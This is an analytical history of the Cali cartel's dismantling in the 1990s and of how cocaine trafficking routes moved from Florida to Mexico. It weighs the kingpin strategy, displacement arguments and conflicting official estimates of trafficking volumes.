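The best evidence came from the organisation's bookkeeping. Kenney reports that when the authorities arrested its chief accountant, Guillermo Pallomari, in 1994, they found computer files on hundreds of accounts. A year later they captured Miguel Rodríguez and found detailed records of payments to prominent Colombians over several years. The records strengthened a criminal investigation known as Proceso 8000, after its file number, which sent several politicians to prison. Samper's campaign treasurer, Santiago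 Medina, went to jail, as did his campaign manager, Fernando Botero, who had since become defence minister. In January 1996 Botero declared that Samper had known about the money. The lower house of Congress, some of whose members were also under investigation, voted that June to close the case against the president, and he served out his term.

For the United States, this confirmed that Cali's influence had reached the top of the Colombian government. A 1986 American law required the president to certify each year which drug-producing and transit countries were cooperating against the trade. A country denied certification lost most American aid, except humanitarian and anti-drug money, and the United States would vote against its loans at the World Bank and similar lenders. President Clinton refused to certify Colombia in March 1996 and again in February 1997. Between the two decisions, his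 government cancelled Samper's visa.

Most of the arrests of Cali's leaders came the summer before decertification, so decertification cannot explain them, though the threat of it may have helped. In March 1995 Clinton had denied Colombia full certification and spared it the penalties only by citing American national interests. Samper also had a personal reason to act. Every month that the Rodríguez Orejuelas stayed free made the accusation against him more believable, so the money they gave his campaign probably did them more harm than good. Decertification more clearly influenced the laws that followed. Between December 1996 and December 1997 Colombia made it easier to confiscate traffickers' property, lengthened their sentences and restored extradition.

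### Seven leaders in fifteen months

General Rosso José Serrano, head of the national police, directed the hunt in Colombia. The dates, roles and Colombian prison sentences below come from the DEA.

| Leader | Role | How the state got him | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilberto Rodríguez Orejuela | Strategy | Arrest, 9 June 1995 | 13 years |
| Henry Loaiza Ceballos | Gunmen | Surrender, 19 June 1995 | Officials linked him to at least three massacres |
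| Víctor Patiño Fómeque | Sea transport | Surrender, 24 June 1995 | 12 years |
| José Santacruz Londoño | American cells | Arrest, 4 July 1995 | Escaped; police killed him in March 1996 |
| Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela | Daily management | Arrest, 6 August 1995 | 21 years |
| Juan Carlos Ramírez Abadía | Senior trafficker | Surrender, March 1996 | 24 years |
| Helmer Herrera | Supply of New York | Surrender, 1 September 1996 | 6 years; killed later |

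Gilberto had escaped a search days earlier by hiding in a hollow bathroom cabinet with an oxygen tank. When police caught him, he had a Spanish translation of a DEA report called "The Kings of Cocaine". They found Miguel in a secret closet. Deseret News' *One man leads to the collapse of Cali cartel* reports that the organisation's head of security, who had protected the leaders and their families for years, secretly helped the DEA. He was the most important informer, and the organisation's surveillance, which relied on taxi drivers and lists of number plates, did not expose him.

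The Colombian police arrested the Cali leaders without the violence of the hunt for Escobar and, as far as anyone has shown, without another alliance like the one with Los Pepes. This is the best evidence that they had become better at catching cartel leaders.

Late in 1996 the brothers pleaded guilty in Colombia to charges that copied the American ones, so that they would not have to face those in the United States. But they went on trafficking from prison. Elaine Shannon reported in *Time* in the late 1990s that police had found evidence that they kept in touch with their aides by mobile phone, fax and internet. Their people had also set up private telephone exchanges in Bogotá, where a clerk would connect a local call from the prison to any number in the world. Miguel's son William oversaw much of the business outside. The Department of Justice's *Cali Cartel Leaders Plead Guilty to Drug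 and Money Laundering Conspiracy Charges* (2006) lists some of the new hiding places for cocaine, including empty chlorine cylinders and containers of pumpkins.

When Colombia restored extradition in December 1997, it did so only for crimes committed after that date. Gilberto and Miguel Rodríguez Orejuela would have been safe from extradition if they had stopped trafficking by then. In 1999 American investigators learned that the brothers were still trafficking and opened a new case. Colombia extradited Gilberto in December 2004 and Miguel in March 2005. In September 2006 both pleaded guilty in Miami, and the judge sentenced each of them to thirty years for what they had done since 1997. Gilberto died in an American prison in 2022.

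The large figures that American officials cited in celebration need qualification. The head of ICE said that Cali had once supplied about 80 percent of the cocaine in the United States. That is probably too high, since Kenney credits all ten core organisations together with about 60 percent. Prosecutors documented about 200 tonnes over more than a decade, or less than 20 tonnes a year in a trade of several hundred tonnes a year, but this is surely only what investigators could prove. The $2.1 billion forfeiture order represented the estimated proceeds of those 200 tonnes, not money found in the brothers' accounts, and the prosecutor in Miami said that it would more than cover whatever assets remained.

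The financial pressure hurt the organisation. From October 1995 the US Treasury published the names of companies and people it considered fronts for the organisation, eventually more than 700 for the two brothers alone. American banks had to freeze their assets, and Colombian banks stopped dealing with them. Colombians called being listed *muerte civil*, or civil death. As part of the settlement, 28 relatives gave up their shares in the family's businesses, and in return the government agreed not to prosecute six of them.

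### Bonner's defence of the kingpin strategy

In *The New Cocaine Cowboys*, a 2010 essay in *Foreign Affairs*, Robert Bonner makes the fullest case for what the two governments did and urges the United States to help Mexico do the same. Bonner ran the DEA from 1990 to 1993, so he is defending his own work, but he also knows what the people in charge thought they were doing.

Bonner writes that Colombia and the United States set out to destroy the Medellín and Cali organisations, "not to prevent drugs from being smuggled into the United States" or to end drug use. On this view, the price of cocaine in Miami is the wrong measure of the campaign's success. He admits that Colombia still has traffickers and still produces cocaine. But the groups are smaller and far weaker than the old ones, and they no longer endanger the state, which in 1990 had seemed close to collapse.

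Bonner argues that a trafficking boss is hard to replace, contrary to common belief, because few people can run a large multinational smuggling business. In his view, an organisation collapses if the state removes both the boss and the lieutenants who could succeed him. Killing one famous man is therefore not enough. Police have to attack the organisation's money, chemicals, transport and communications together until it is too weak to protect its leaders. The state must then lock the leaders up somewhere they cannot go on working. Colombian prisons did not stop them, so Bonner calls extradition indispensable. He thinks the campaign would have finished sooner if Colombia had never banned extradition.

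Bonner adds that the state should take on one organisation at a time and rely on police and prosecutors more than on soldiers, who are not trained to recruit informants or build a court case. He says it should screen officers with lie detectors before giving them intelligence, and that it needs laws that allow wiretaps and make conspiracy and money laundering crimes. He also claims that Colombia could not have made its later gains against left-wing guerrillas if the two organisations had still been in its way.

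The history of Cali supports much of this. The brothers' years in Colombian prisons show why he stresses extradition so heavily, and nobody rebuilt the organisation after they left. His advice to divide and conquer matches the order of events but makes them sound cleaner than they were, since Cali had helped to pay for Los Pepes while the state was focused on Escobar.

Bonner's account of the goal is less convincing, because he has narrowed it somewhat in hindsight. When the DEA adopted its Kingpin Strategy in 1992, under Bonner, it reasoned that breaking up the major organisations would have the greatest impact on the drug trade. It wanted to destroy their capacity to produce and distribute "massive amounts of illegal drugs". Officials continued to treat supply as relevant. When a reporter asked in 2006 whether the fall of Cali had raised or lowered the supply of cocaine, Walters claimed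 that coca cultivation had dropped and that there were signs of less cocaine. The narrower aim was still a real one, and it was more urgent for Colombians who had lived through 1989.

### Norte del Valle and the small exporters

Terry Nelson, who had spent thirty years in American border and customs enforcement, replied to Bonner in a letter to the journal. Nelson argued that Bonner should have written only that destroying *some* drug cartels was possible, because as long as people pay for drugs, someone will replace every boss the police remove.

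The DEA reports that experienced traffickers who had been overshadowed by the Cali leaders became more prominent after 1995. The most powerful came from the north of Valle del Cauca, the department whose capital is Cali, and outsiders called them the Norte del Valle cartel. They were never as united as the Cali leaders, and in the early 2000s two of their chiefs, Diego Montoya and Wilber Varela, fought a war against each other. In 2006 the head of the DEA described the group as fragmented, with its main leaders facing American charges.

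Many smaller firms worked around them. General Serrano counted between 350 and 400 trafficking groups in Colombia at the end of the 1990s, and a researcher who interviewed police intelligence counted 438. Many had only ten to fifteen members and did a single job, such as moving coca paste or refining base. Thomas Constantine, who led the DEA after Bonner, told Shannon that the business had "atomized". He said the new groups lacked the money and political skill of the Cali leaders, and "that type of clout and power to intimidate doesn't exist anymore".

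Constantine was right about the politics, but the trade was less scattered than one would expect from the number of firms. In October 1999 Colombian police arrested Alejandro Bernal, whose network, according to the DEA, had been moving between 20 and 30 tons of cocaine a month to the United States through Mexico. That would be at least 240 tons a year, perhaps a third or more of Colombia's annual cocaine exports earlier in the decade. If the estimate is roughly correct, a transport contractor little known outside the police was handling as much cocaine as a famous cartel. Small firms could specialise because a few big carriers moved cocaine for many of them.

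### Kenney on how traffickers learn

In *When Criminals Out-Smart the State*, Kenney (1999) argues that traffickers learn in much the same way as lawful companies, which helps explain why the trade recovered so quickly. A trafficking organisation tries something, notes the result, keeps what works and stores the knowledge in manuals, routines and people's memories, so it can outlive the person who discovered it. Kenney considers the usual explanations, that Colombia lacked money or that corruption had weakened its will, incomplete because they leave out the traffickers.

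Kenney's best example predates the fall of Cali. In late 1981 American aircraft chased a plane carrying cocaine for the Medellín organisation. The crew threw the load into the Gulf of Mexico, and Max Mermelstein, who was in charge of the shipment, noticed that the packages floated. He began to experiment with dropping cocaine at sea for speedboats to collect. His team used packages of flour to find a wrapping that would survive the impact and keep out water, then taught the technique to the packers in Colombia, who needed several expensive attempts to get it right. American police caught Mermelstein in 1985, but the Medellín organisation went on using his method. Other groups copied it, and some were apparently still using it around 2000.

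Enforcement can even make traffickers more productive. When the government restricted the chemicals used to process coca leaf, chemists tried substitutes, and one extracted 10 to 15 percent more from the leaf. After Operation Green Ice, the Cali leaders jointly paid for a counterintelligence unit of financial experts and former police officers to work out how the DEA had fooled them.

Kenney calls this single-loop learning, a term from the study of business organisations for changing the method while keeping the goal. The traffickers' goal was to make as much profit as possible. In double-loop learning the goal changes too, and he thinks this happened after the arrests of the 1990s. The survivors concluded that the old organisations had been too big and their leaders too visible. They chose to stay small, do one job and write little down, and once extradition returned they increasingly left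 the dangerous final journey to Mexican and other foreign groups. They gave up considerable profit for a better chance of staying free. Kenney expects such groups to adapt faster than the old ones because news and decisions pass through fewer layers of management.

Kenney's account of the traffickers' behaviour is persuasive, but the evidence that they learned is weaker than it looks. If police arrest the traffickers whose operations are large and careless, those who remain will run small, careful ones even if none of them has learned anything. Kenney cites officials who believed that the survivors had deliberately drawn lessons, and surely some had, but his interviews and court stories can't show how many. He also infers the traffickers' success partly from the rise in Colombian cocaine production during the 1990s, but much of that rise happened because coca growing shifted from Peru to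 Colombia after Peruvian leaf prices fell in 1995.

The Cali leaders are an awkward case for the theory that traffickers adapt faster than the police. Traffickers as a whole probably did, but the Cali leaders lost, even though no traffickers studied the police more carefully. The retired colonel who had commanded the Search Bloc in Cali told Kenney that the organisation got its list of police vehicles too late to help Miguel Rodríguez. Its written records, which Kenney treats as its memory, helped convict the politicians it had paid. The police were also learning, and went from a dog and a load of concrete posts to tapped phone cards and an informer who headed the cartel's security.

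### Fragmentation and the safety of the state

Judged by the safety of the state, the break-up of the cocaine industry into hundreds of small groups was close to what Colombia should have wanted. A group of fifteen people that refines coca base cannot bomb a capital city or pay for a presidential campaign, and it has no political importance if another group replaces it. Critics often treat the small groups as proof that the campaign failed, and an article reposted by GeoGarage (2025) argues that today's loose networks of subcontractors are harder to disrupt than the old hierarchies. That is a problem for an agency that wants to stop cocaine, but it matters much less to the government's survival.

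The trouble with Bonner's argument is that not all of the successors were small. Walters listed the groups that took over the trade from Cali, and they included the right-wing paramilitaries and the FARC, Colombia's largest left-wing guerrilla army, along with smaller traffickers. Both armies had thousands of fighters and got part of their money from cocaine. In the late 1990s the FARC was overrunning army bases. The paramilitaries also took up bribing politicians and threatened them with guns, and from 2006 Colombian courts convicted dozens of members of Congress for alliances with the paramilitaries.

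Whether the campaign looks like a success depends a good deal on the date. Bonner's claim that the problem was manageable seemed reasonable in 2010, when he was writing and the state had recovered, but it would have seemed absurd in 1998. Colombian generals that year had less to fear from traffickers than in 1989, but much more to fear from guerrillas with drug money. The Cato Institute (2011), which opposed exporting the Colombian model to Mexico, was right to call the victory less complete than its supporters claimed.

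The arrests were not responsible for all of this. The guerrillas gained mainly because coca growing moved into regions they controlled, which would have enriched them with or without the Rodríguez Orejuelas. The fall of the Cali cartel probably removed buyers and rivals strong enough to limit what the armed groups could take, but nobody has measured how much the groups gained as a result. There is also little sign that leaving the Cali leaders in place would have protected the state, since they had already interfered in a presidential election.

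Later events suggest that large armed groups, rather than trafficking itself, endanger Colombia. The FARC disarmed as an organisation in 2017, and smaller gangs moved into the coca regions it had left, where the government had never delivered the help it promised to farmers. RUSI, a British defence institute, calls the result "micro-cartelization". The gangs make life miserable for people in those regions, but they are less of a threat to the government in Bogotá than the FARC was.

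Cocaine also still leaves from Cali. The DEA (2025) described a network that loaded at least 43 tonnes onto commercial flights at the city's airport between 2016 and 2023, disguised in boxes of fruit and bound for a Colombian island in the Caribbean. Boats then took it to Central America. That is roughly six tonnes a year, about a third of the annual amount prosecutors could document for the Rodríguez Orejuelas. The smugglers depended on corrupt police officers but, unlike the Rodríguez Orejuelas, had no help from a president's campaign manager.

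## The case that enforcement moved the trade: how Mexican groups took over

Gootenberg accepts that Colombia broke the Medellín and Cali organisations, but he thinks the main effect on the cocaine trade was to move it to Mexico. In his account, American pressure has pushed the trade closer to the United States at each stage of its history, and each time it has grown larger and more violent. He calls this "blowback", a term for harm that a government's operations abroad later do to its own interests.

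Gootenberg begins with the legal industry of the early 1900s, when Peru exported up to ten tonnes of cocaine a year, mostly for medicine, and nobody fought over it. In 1948 and 1949 a pro-American military government closed the last legal factories and jailed some of the manufacturers. Others taught smugglers their methods, and production spread to Bolivia. Chileans ran the trade until General Pinochet's crackdown of 1973 opened it to Colombians. A few years earlier, President Nixon's campaigns against Mexican marijuana and French heroin had left American dealers looking for something else to sell, and cocaine was easier to hide. Enforcement in Florida and against Escobar then moved the business to Mexico, and Gootenberg treats the violence there after 2006 as the latest result of these crackdowns.

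The pattern is less regular than he makes it sound. Bolivia and Chile are south of Peru, so the first moves took the trade away from the United States. Havana, a smuggling centre in the 1950s, is far closer to Florida than Medellín is, and Fidel Castro's revolution, not an American drug agency, drove the traffickers out of Cuba. The move from Florida to Mexico is much better documented than the earlier ones, so it is the best test of the argument.

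### The crackdown in South Florida

In 1982 President Reagan created the South Florida Task Force and put Vice President George H. W. Bush in charge. Bagley's *Carteles de la droga* (2011) describes it as the first attempt to coordinate federal police work and military equipment against drugs. Gootenberg writes that it had more than two thousand agents, with radar, interceptor aircraft and naval patrols. Similar operations closed the smugglers' bases in the Bahamas. He writes that the Colombians were pulling out of the Caribbean route by the late 1980s.

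Robert Bonner, who later ran the DEA and wrote the defence of the kingpin strategy, was one of the first people to describe this as displacement. In 1987 he was the chief federal prosecutor in Los Angeles, where cocaine was arriving in quantities the police had never seen. Bonner explained that Florida had a "natural ocean chokepoint" where the authorities could seriously hamper smuggling by air and sea (Los Angeles Times, *Cocaine Floods Southland via Colombia-Mexico Link*, 1987). The Colombians were losing so much there that they preferred Mexico, although the route was thousands of miles longer and much more expensive. John Hensley, a senior customs official, thought the shift had begun within the previous four years, after "a full court press" in Florida.

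Both men had a reason to say this, because it made the cocaine in Los Angeles look like a side effect of success elsewhere. But they were well placed to see the change, and a DEA spokesman admitted in the same article that the smugglers were "beating us to death". DEA agents in the Los Angeles region seized 8,605 pounds of cocaine in 1987, up from 2,231 the year before, though part of that increase came from extra agents and money.

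Bagley adds that Colombia's first serious crackdown on the traffickers also helped open the new route. After Escobar's men murdered Rodrigo Lara Bonilla in 1984, the leaders of both organisations hid in Panama for several months. General Manuel Noriega, the country's ruler, became their partner and helped them begin sending cocaine through Panama and Central America to Mexico. The American-backed Contras were fighting the government of Nicaragua at the time, and the disorder gave smugglers remote airstrips and officials they could bribe.

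### Smugglers with a route to rent

Mexican smugglers were already in business. *Drug Control* (1996), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, lists what made Mexico attractive: a 2,000-mile land border, thirty years of heroin and marijuana smuggling, and families with members on both sides. A Colombian trafficker who hired a Mexican group gained the use of its drivers, warehouses and crossing points, and the help of the officials it paid.

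Those officials were part of a long-standing arrangement. The Institutional Revolutionary Party, or PRI, governed Mexico for 71 years until 2000. Gootenberg describes tacit understandings in which governors, police and army commanders took a share of smuggling profits. In return, they protected the smugglers and limited how visible and violent they could be. The Los Angeles Times (1988) reported an undercover operation in which American agents negotiated for five tons of Bolivian cocaine at $25 million. Former and serving Mexican officials had allegedly promised to protect the load as it crossed Mexico.

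In the late 1970s Mexico sent 10,000 soldiers into the mountains of Sinaloa and neighbouring states, the old centre of opium and marijuana growing, while aircraft sprayed the crops with herbicide. According to the San Diego Reader, Miguel Ángel Félix Gallardo, Rafael Caro Quintero and Ernesto Fonseca left Sinaloa for Guadalajara to escape this operation. Their organisation, the Guadalajara group, became the first big Mexican carrier of Colombian cocaine, and American officials believed that by the early to mid-1980s it was moving up to two tons a month.

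Their link to South America was Juan Ramón Matta-Ballesteros, a Honduran whom the DEA credits with pioneering the Mexican cocaine route. The DEA dates his work with the group to the mid-1970s, years before the Florida task force was created. So some cocaine would have gone through Mexico even without the Florida crackdown, although probably much less.

In 1985 traffickers from the group kidnapped, tortured and murdered Enrique Camarena, a DEA agent working in Guadalajara. A DEA source told the Los Angeles Times that Camarena had been costing them millions in cocaine just as they were opening the new route. The murder exposed the officials who protected the group, and the American reaction made it much harder for them to continue. Mexico imprisoned Caro Quintero. Félix Gallardo spread his people across the northwest before President Carlos Salinas's government arrested him in 1989. The Arellano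 Félix brothers inherited his business in Tijuana, Caro Quintero's brothers ran Sonora, and other former associates built up groups in Sinaloa and Ciudad Juárez.

Mexico was in effect trying the kingpin strategy on the Guadalajara cartel while Colombia was still losing its fight against Escobar. The strategy broke up the cartel, but during the four years this took, Mexico's share of the cocaine reaching the United States rose from very little to at least a third.

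### From a fee to half the load

At first the Mexican groups worked for money. Gootenberg says they charged $1,000 to $2,000 a kilo. Hensley's 1987 estimate of about 10 percent of the volume is similar, since a tenth of a kilo was worth $1,500 when a kilo sold for $15,000.

In the late 1980s, according to the DEA, Colombian traffickers switched to paying Mexican transporters in cocaine, typically 35 to 50 percent of each shipment. The agency credits the idea to Juan García Ábrego, who smuggled for the Cali cartel from the Yucatán to Texas and New York. Gootenberg puts the share at 40 to 50 percent and says the Mexicans won it by bargaining hard with Colombians who were under heavy political pressure at home.

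At $15,000 a kilo, a load of 1,000 kilos was worth $15 million. A group working for a fee earned $1 million to $2 million, while one that kept 400 to 500 kilos had cocaine worth $6 million to $7.5 million, or 3 to 7.5 times as much.

The higher figure overstates profit, because the Mexicans had to find buyers, store the cocaine and pay people in American cities, who risked prison. Prices also varied a good deal, and in 1987 some kilos sold for as little as $10,000. Under the terms Bagley describes, the Mexicans also took on the risk of losing the load, since they guaranteed delivery of the Colombians' half and paid an agreed price for it if they failed. If they lost one load in five and owed about $3,900 a kilo, the wholesale price in the Andes in 1989, a half share would bring in an average of $5.6 million a load rather than $7.5 million. If they instead owed the full American price, it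 would bring in $4.5 million, still more than twice the highest fee.

The example also makes the Colombians look weaker than they were. Five hundred kilos were worth $7.5 million in Los Angeles, but replacing them at the Andean price cost only about $2 million, roughly as much as the higher cash fee. Hensley spoke of a "glut" of cocaine in South America. As long as the Colombians had more cocaine than they could get across the border, they could give half of it away cheaply. The greater harm to them came later, because every load left the Mexicans with hundreds of kilos to sell in competition with them. The change in payment therefore helped the Mexicans become the stronger side, but it does not prove that they already were.

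In *Why a Drug War Victory…Hurts*, the journalist William Rempel traces the change to a single police raid. In September 1989, agents found more than 21 tons of cocaine in a warehouse in Sylmar, a district of Los Angeles. It is still the largest cocaine seizure in United States history. In Rempel's account, the events began with a pay dispute between the Mexican smugglers and their Colombian employers and ended with Medellín and Cali giving up the American market to the Mexicans.

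The raid may well have hastened the new terms, but the Colombians did not leave the market in 1989. They could not do without Mexican smugglers, but they still had most of the customers. The Los Angeles Times' *Route for Cocaine Outlined in Report* (1990) describes the Sylmar operation, based on a DEA intelligence document. Colombian traffickers flew the cocaine to the Juárez area, and Mexican smugglers drove it over the border to El Paso, about 300 kilos at a time, usually in the boot of a Mercury Marquis. Refrigerated lorries took it on to Los Angeles, where Colombian distributors were to collect it for sale in California, New York and Florida.

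### Carrillo Fuentes and the wholesale market

Amado Carrillo Fuentes was the most successful of the traffickers who emerged from the Guadalajara break-up. In the mid-1980s Pablo Acosta had helped set up a base for cocaine at Ojinaga, a small town on the Texas border, where cargo planes brought in loads from Cali. Carrillo Fuentes later took over the area and the Ciudad Juárez organisation. His command of the air routes earned him the nickname "Lord of the Skies".

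Traffickers used larger planes as the business grew. The older twin-engine planes carried 800 to 1,000 kilos. From 1994, some groups used stripped-out Boeing 727-type passenger jets, which could deliver up to ten tonnes and outrun the aircraft that Mexico and the United States used to track them. GAO knew of eight such deliveries by 1996. The jets refuelled in Mexico and flew back to Colombia full of cash. In November 1995, Mexican federal and state police helped unload a jet that carried between six and ten tonnes.

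The Juárez group had high-level official protection. In 1997 Mexico discovered that General Jesús Gutiérrez Rebollo, the head of its drug agency, was working with the group. Its leader, Carrillo Fuentes, died that July from complications of plastic surgery, and his brother Vicente took over amid a violent turf war. Two years later, in his congressional testimony *Drug Control*, Benjamin Nelson (1999), a GAO director, still rated the organisation as powerful and dangerous as the Medellín and Cali cartels had been.

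Estimates of traffickers' income and bribes in these years vary widely, and some seem too high. Gootenberg cites estimates of Mexico's income from drug exports in the mid-1990s that range from $10 billion (American) to $30 billion (Mexican). But the roughly 300 tons of cocaine that entered the United States in 1994 would have been worth about $4.5 billion at $15,000 a kilo, and the Colombians owned a large part of it. If either estimate is right, the rest must have come from marijuana, heroin and sales further down the chain. Nelson repeated an American estimate that Mexican traffickers spent up to $6 billion a year on bribes, which is more than the whole cocaine supply would have been worth at that price. A study that Gootenberg cites puts cocaine traffickers' bribes at $460 million in 1993, up from at most about $3 million in 1983. The 1993 figure is easier to believe, though it still exceeded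 the Mexican attorney general's entire budget.

Payment in cocaine pushed the Mexican groups into wholesaling, and Gootenberg estimates that selling their own supply multiplied their profits five to tenfold. They started in the western United States, where Mexican gangs were already selling drugs, and later expanded to New York. The DEA concluded from two investigations in 1996 and 1997 that Mexican traffickers had displaced some of the Colombian organisations that traditionally dominated the city. One transport cell linked to Carrillo Fuentes was bringing in at least 1.5 tons a month, usually hidden under fruit and vegetables. Agents found 1,630 kilos of its cocaine in a shipment of chopped carrots.

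Even so, the takeover was incomplete at the end of the century. According to the American government's *National Drug Threat Assessment 2002*, Colombian organisations still controlled most wholesale cocaine in New England, the New York area and the mid-Atlantic states, while Mexican groups largely controlled it in the west and southwest. General Óscar Naranjo, a former head of Colombia's police, told The Standard that the 1990s had been "a sort of division of labor", with Colombians producing the cocaine and Mexicans moving it.

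### When the route moved

If the campaign against the Colombian leaders drove cocaine into Mexico, most of the move should have come after their fall. Gootenberg cites State Department estimates that a third of the cocaine for the American market entered through Mexico in 1989, half in 1992 and 75 to 85 percent by the late 1990s. But GAO's *Drug Control* (1993) cites a DEA estimate that the share was already two-thirds in 1990, which suggests that more of the move came before the leaders fell.

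The later figures are lower than Gootenberg's. GAO's *Drug Control* (1997) reports that about 52 percent of the cocaine bound for the United States in 1996 passed through Mexico and Central America together. The *Annual Assessment of Cocaine Movement* (1998), from the White House drug policy office (ONDCP), puts the share at 54 percent for 1997. ONDCP's *Estimation of Cocaine Availability 1996-2000* (2002) gives the tonnes moved by each route, which work out to a share of 66 percent for 2000.

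| Year | Share through Mexico | Source | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1985 | "Minimal" | DEA, in Los Angeles Times | Florida crackdown under way; murder of Camarena |
| 1987 | 30–40% | DEA, in Los Angeles Times | Colombia extradites Lehder, then stops extraditions |
| 1989 | One-third | State Department, in Gootenberg | Murder of Galán; arrest of Félix Gallardo |
| 1990 | Two-thirds | DEA, in GAO | Gaviria offers traffickers terms |
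| 1992 | Half | State Department, in Gootenberg | Escobar escapes from prison |
| 1994 | Up to 70% | GAO | First year after Escobar's death |
| 1996 | 52%, with Central America | GAO | First year after the main Cali arrests |
| 1997 | 54%, with Central America | ONDCP | Death of Carrillo Fuentes |
| Late 1990s | 75–85% | Gootenberg | Small exporters succeed Cali |
| 2000 | 66%, with Central America | ONDCP | PRI loses the presidency |

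The case that enforcement moved the trade depends a good deal on which figures are right. In Gootenberg's figures, Mexico's share rose most after 1992, at about the time the Colombian leaders fell. In the others, it rose steeply between 1985 and 1990, changed little up to 1994, and was then somewhat lower for several years.

The evidence from Sylmar favours the second version. Ledgers showed about 70 tonnes of cocaine over 89 days in the summer of 1989, according to the Los Angeles Times (1990). On the highest reading of GAO's figures for 1990, the United States was importing about 525 tonnes a year, or some 130 tonnes every three months. One Mexican-run warehouse would then have handled more than half of all imports in those 89 days. The Colombians had sped up their shipments shortly before the raid, so the share for the whole year was probably lower, but "a third" looks too small.

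None of these figures is precise, and the low ones for the late 1990s come from a new method, so the apparent drop after 1994 may not be real. Analysts counted smuggling trips that they had detected or had good intelligence about, which missed much of the cocaine in commercial cargo. ONDCP's consultants also worked backwards from American consumption, using data on seizures and smuggling costs to divide the cocaine among entry points. They estimated that only 41 to 49 percent crossed the southwestern border between 1996 and 2000, and that more entered through Florida than across the border in every year except 2000. Their method may overstate Florida's share, but the results are another reason to doubt that 75 to 85 percent of the traffic went through Mexico.

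Gootenberg's own figures also show half of the cocaine moving through Mexico by 1992, the year before Escobar died and three years before the main Cali arrests. Those events cannot have caused a shift that was already so far along. The Florida crackdown fits the timing much better, since the Mexican share took off within about five years of the task force's creation. This weakens his argument that the war on the Colombian cartels diverted the route, but not his broader claim about American pressure.

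Mexico's share of the trade could also have risen because the trade grew, without any fall in traffic through Florida. If imports rose from 150 tonnes, all through Florida, to 240 tonnes, with 35 percent through Mexico, Florida would still handle 156 tonnes. In 1987 officials said that most cocaine was still arriving in Florida. By ONDCP's count of trips, 138 to 220 tonnes a year left South America for the United States by the Caribbean route between 1996 and 2000, more than smugglers brought into the whole country in 1980. The crackdown probably sent much of the trade's growth to Mexico, and may have reduced traffic through Florida for some years, but it did not end trafficking through the Caribbean.

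### When the power moved

Mexican groups gained bargaining power and profit more slowly than they gained traffic. The DEA dates the change to payment in cocaine to the late 1980s, although Bagley's account seems to put it in the 1990s. Mexican groups then took control of wholesale markets city by city, a process that was still incomplete in 2002. The Colombian leaders fell too late to explain the first large Mexican loads, but their fall could have affected who profited from the later ones.

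Bagley explains that the small Colombian firms that replaced Cali could move far less cocaine, so they needed partners abroad, and each had less bargaining power than the Rodríguez Orejuelas. Mexican wholesalers were gaining ground in New York, where Cali had been strong, a year or two after Cali's leaders went to prison. The return of extradition gave Colombian traffickers another reason to leave the last leg of the route to foreigners, as Kenney argued.

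A simpler explanation also fits the dates. By 1996 the Mexican groups had been receiving their own cocaine for most of a decade and were likely to look for customers further east, regardless of who ran Cali. The DEA also reports that the Colombian groups that rose after Cali's fall returned to Caribbean routes, and in 1995 it opened a new division in Puerto Rico to deal with the traffic. Those groups, at least, avoided handing over half of every load to Mexican traffickers. The arrests probably strengthened the Mexican groups' position, but nobody has shown by how much.

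### Border, trade and politics

Gootenberg himself lists other causes besides American drug policy. The most obvious is the land border, which lets a smuggler split a large load among hundreds of cars. But the same border existed in 1975, when little cocaine crossed it. Geography explains why traffickers under pressure in Florida chose Mexico, but not why they did so in the 1980s.

Growing trade made smuggling easier, because customs officers can search only a small part of the traffic. Gootenberg mentions the commercial boom before and after the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) took effect in 1994, but NAFTA itself came too late to start the move to Mexico. If it had greatly increased cocaine traffic, Mexico's share should have jumped after 1994. Gootenberg's figures could include such a jump, since they rise from half in 1992 to at least 75 percent by the late 1990s, but the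 other official estimates show none. The Sylmar cocaine also crossed the border in private cars, not commercial freight. Trade may have mattered more for keeping the route open once smugglers were hiding cocaine among vegetables.

Mexican politics is harder to separate from the cocaine trade. The economy collapsed in the 1980s, the PRI was losing control, and its old limits on smuggling were breaking down. Under Salinas, who governed from 1988 to 1994, the top anti-drug prosecutor allegedly sold police and border posts for as much as a million dollars each. But the cocaine route was already busy when Salinas took office, and much of the money that corrupted his officials came from cocaine. Weak government let the traffickers in, and their money weakened it further. Given these dates, corruption under Salinas better explains why the Mexican groups became so rich and hard to remove than why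 the Colombians first hired them.

Bonner's testimony counts against the idea that cocaine moved to Los Angeles mainly because customers were moving west, as the seizures there might suggest. He said in 1987 that cocaine from Los Angeles was turning up increasingly in Chicago, Detroit and even New York. A smuggler who was only following demand would hardly have sent it to New York through California.

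Most likely, the trade moved when it did because of the crackdown in Florida, and went to Mexico because of the country's border with the United States and its existing smugglers. A radar net off Florida would have shifted less of the trade if Mexico had had no experienced smugglers. Without the crackdown, those smugglers would probably still have won some of the business, but more slowly.

### What would settle it

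The American government could not measure displacement while it was happening. GAO's 1990 report *Drug Interdiction* acknowledged that seizures and patrols might deter some smugglers and lead others to change their methods, but found no good measures of how well the programmes worked. According to GAO's February 1993 report *Drug Control*, the military's interdiction budget still grew from $212 million in 1989 to more than $900 million in 1993, without reducing the flow of cocaine into the country. Smugglers' losses were too small relative to their profits to matter much.

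Smaller crackdowns with clear dates are better tests of whether enforcement moves the trade. According to GAO's *Drug Control* report of April 1996, US officials believed that smugglers moved some of their business from the Bahamas to Puerto Rico after 1993 because interdiction had made the Bahamas riskier. American agencies then stepped up operations around Puerto Rico. ONDCP reported that direct shipments to the island fell by a third in 1997, while shipments to Haiti rose by about half.

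In 1990 the American and Mexican governments set up a helicopter force to stop cocaine flights into northern Mexico. GAO reported in 1993 that the force had to cover more and more of the country because traffickers had changed their habits. An American intelligence review, the *Interagency Assessment of Mexican Northern Border Response Force (NBRF)*, found that Guatemala's role in the trade appeared to have grown as well.

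These cases make it more plausible that a much bigger crackdown in Florida had pushed smugglers towards Mexico. They do not give a displacement ratio, because the increase in Haiti and the fall in Puerto Rico are percentages of different and uncertain amounts. Trip counts do not give a reliable ratio either. Known smuggling flights through the region fell from 217 in 1993 to 86 in 1996, while known voyages rose from 174 to 246. If each voyage carried as much as a flight, 72 new voyages for 131 lost flights would give a ratio of 0.55. But a small plane carried a tonne at most and a large fishing boat could carry eleven, so smugglers may well have moved more cocaine in fewer trips.

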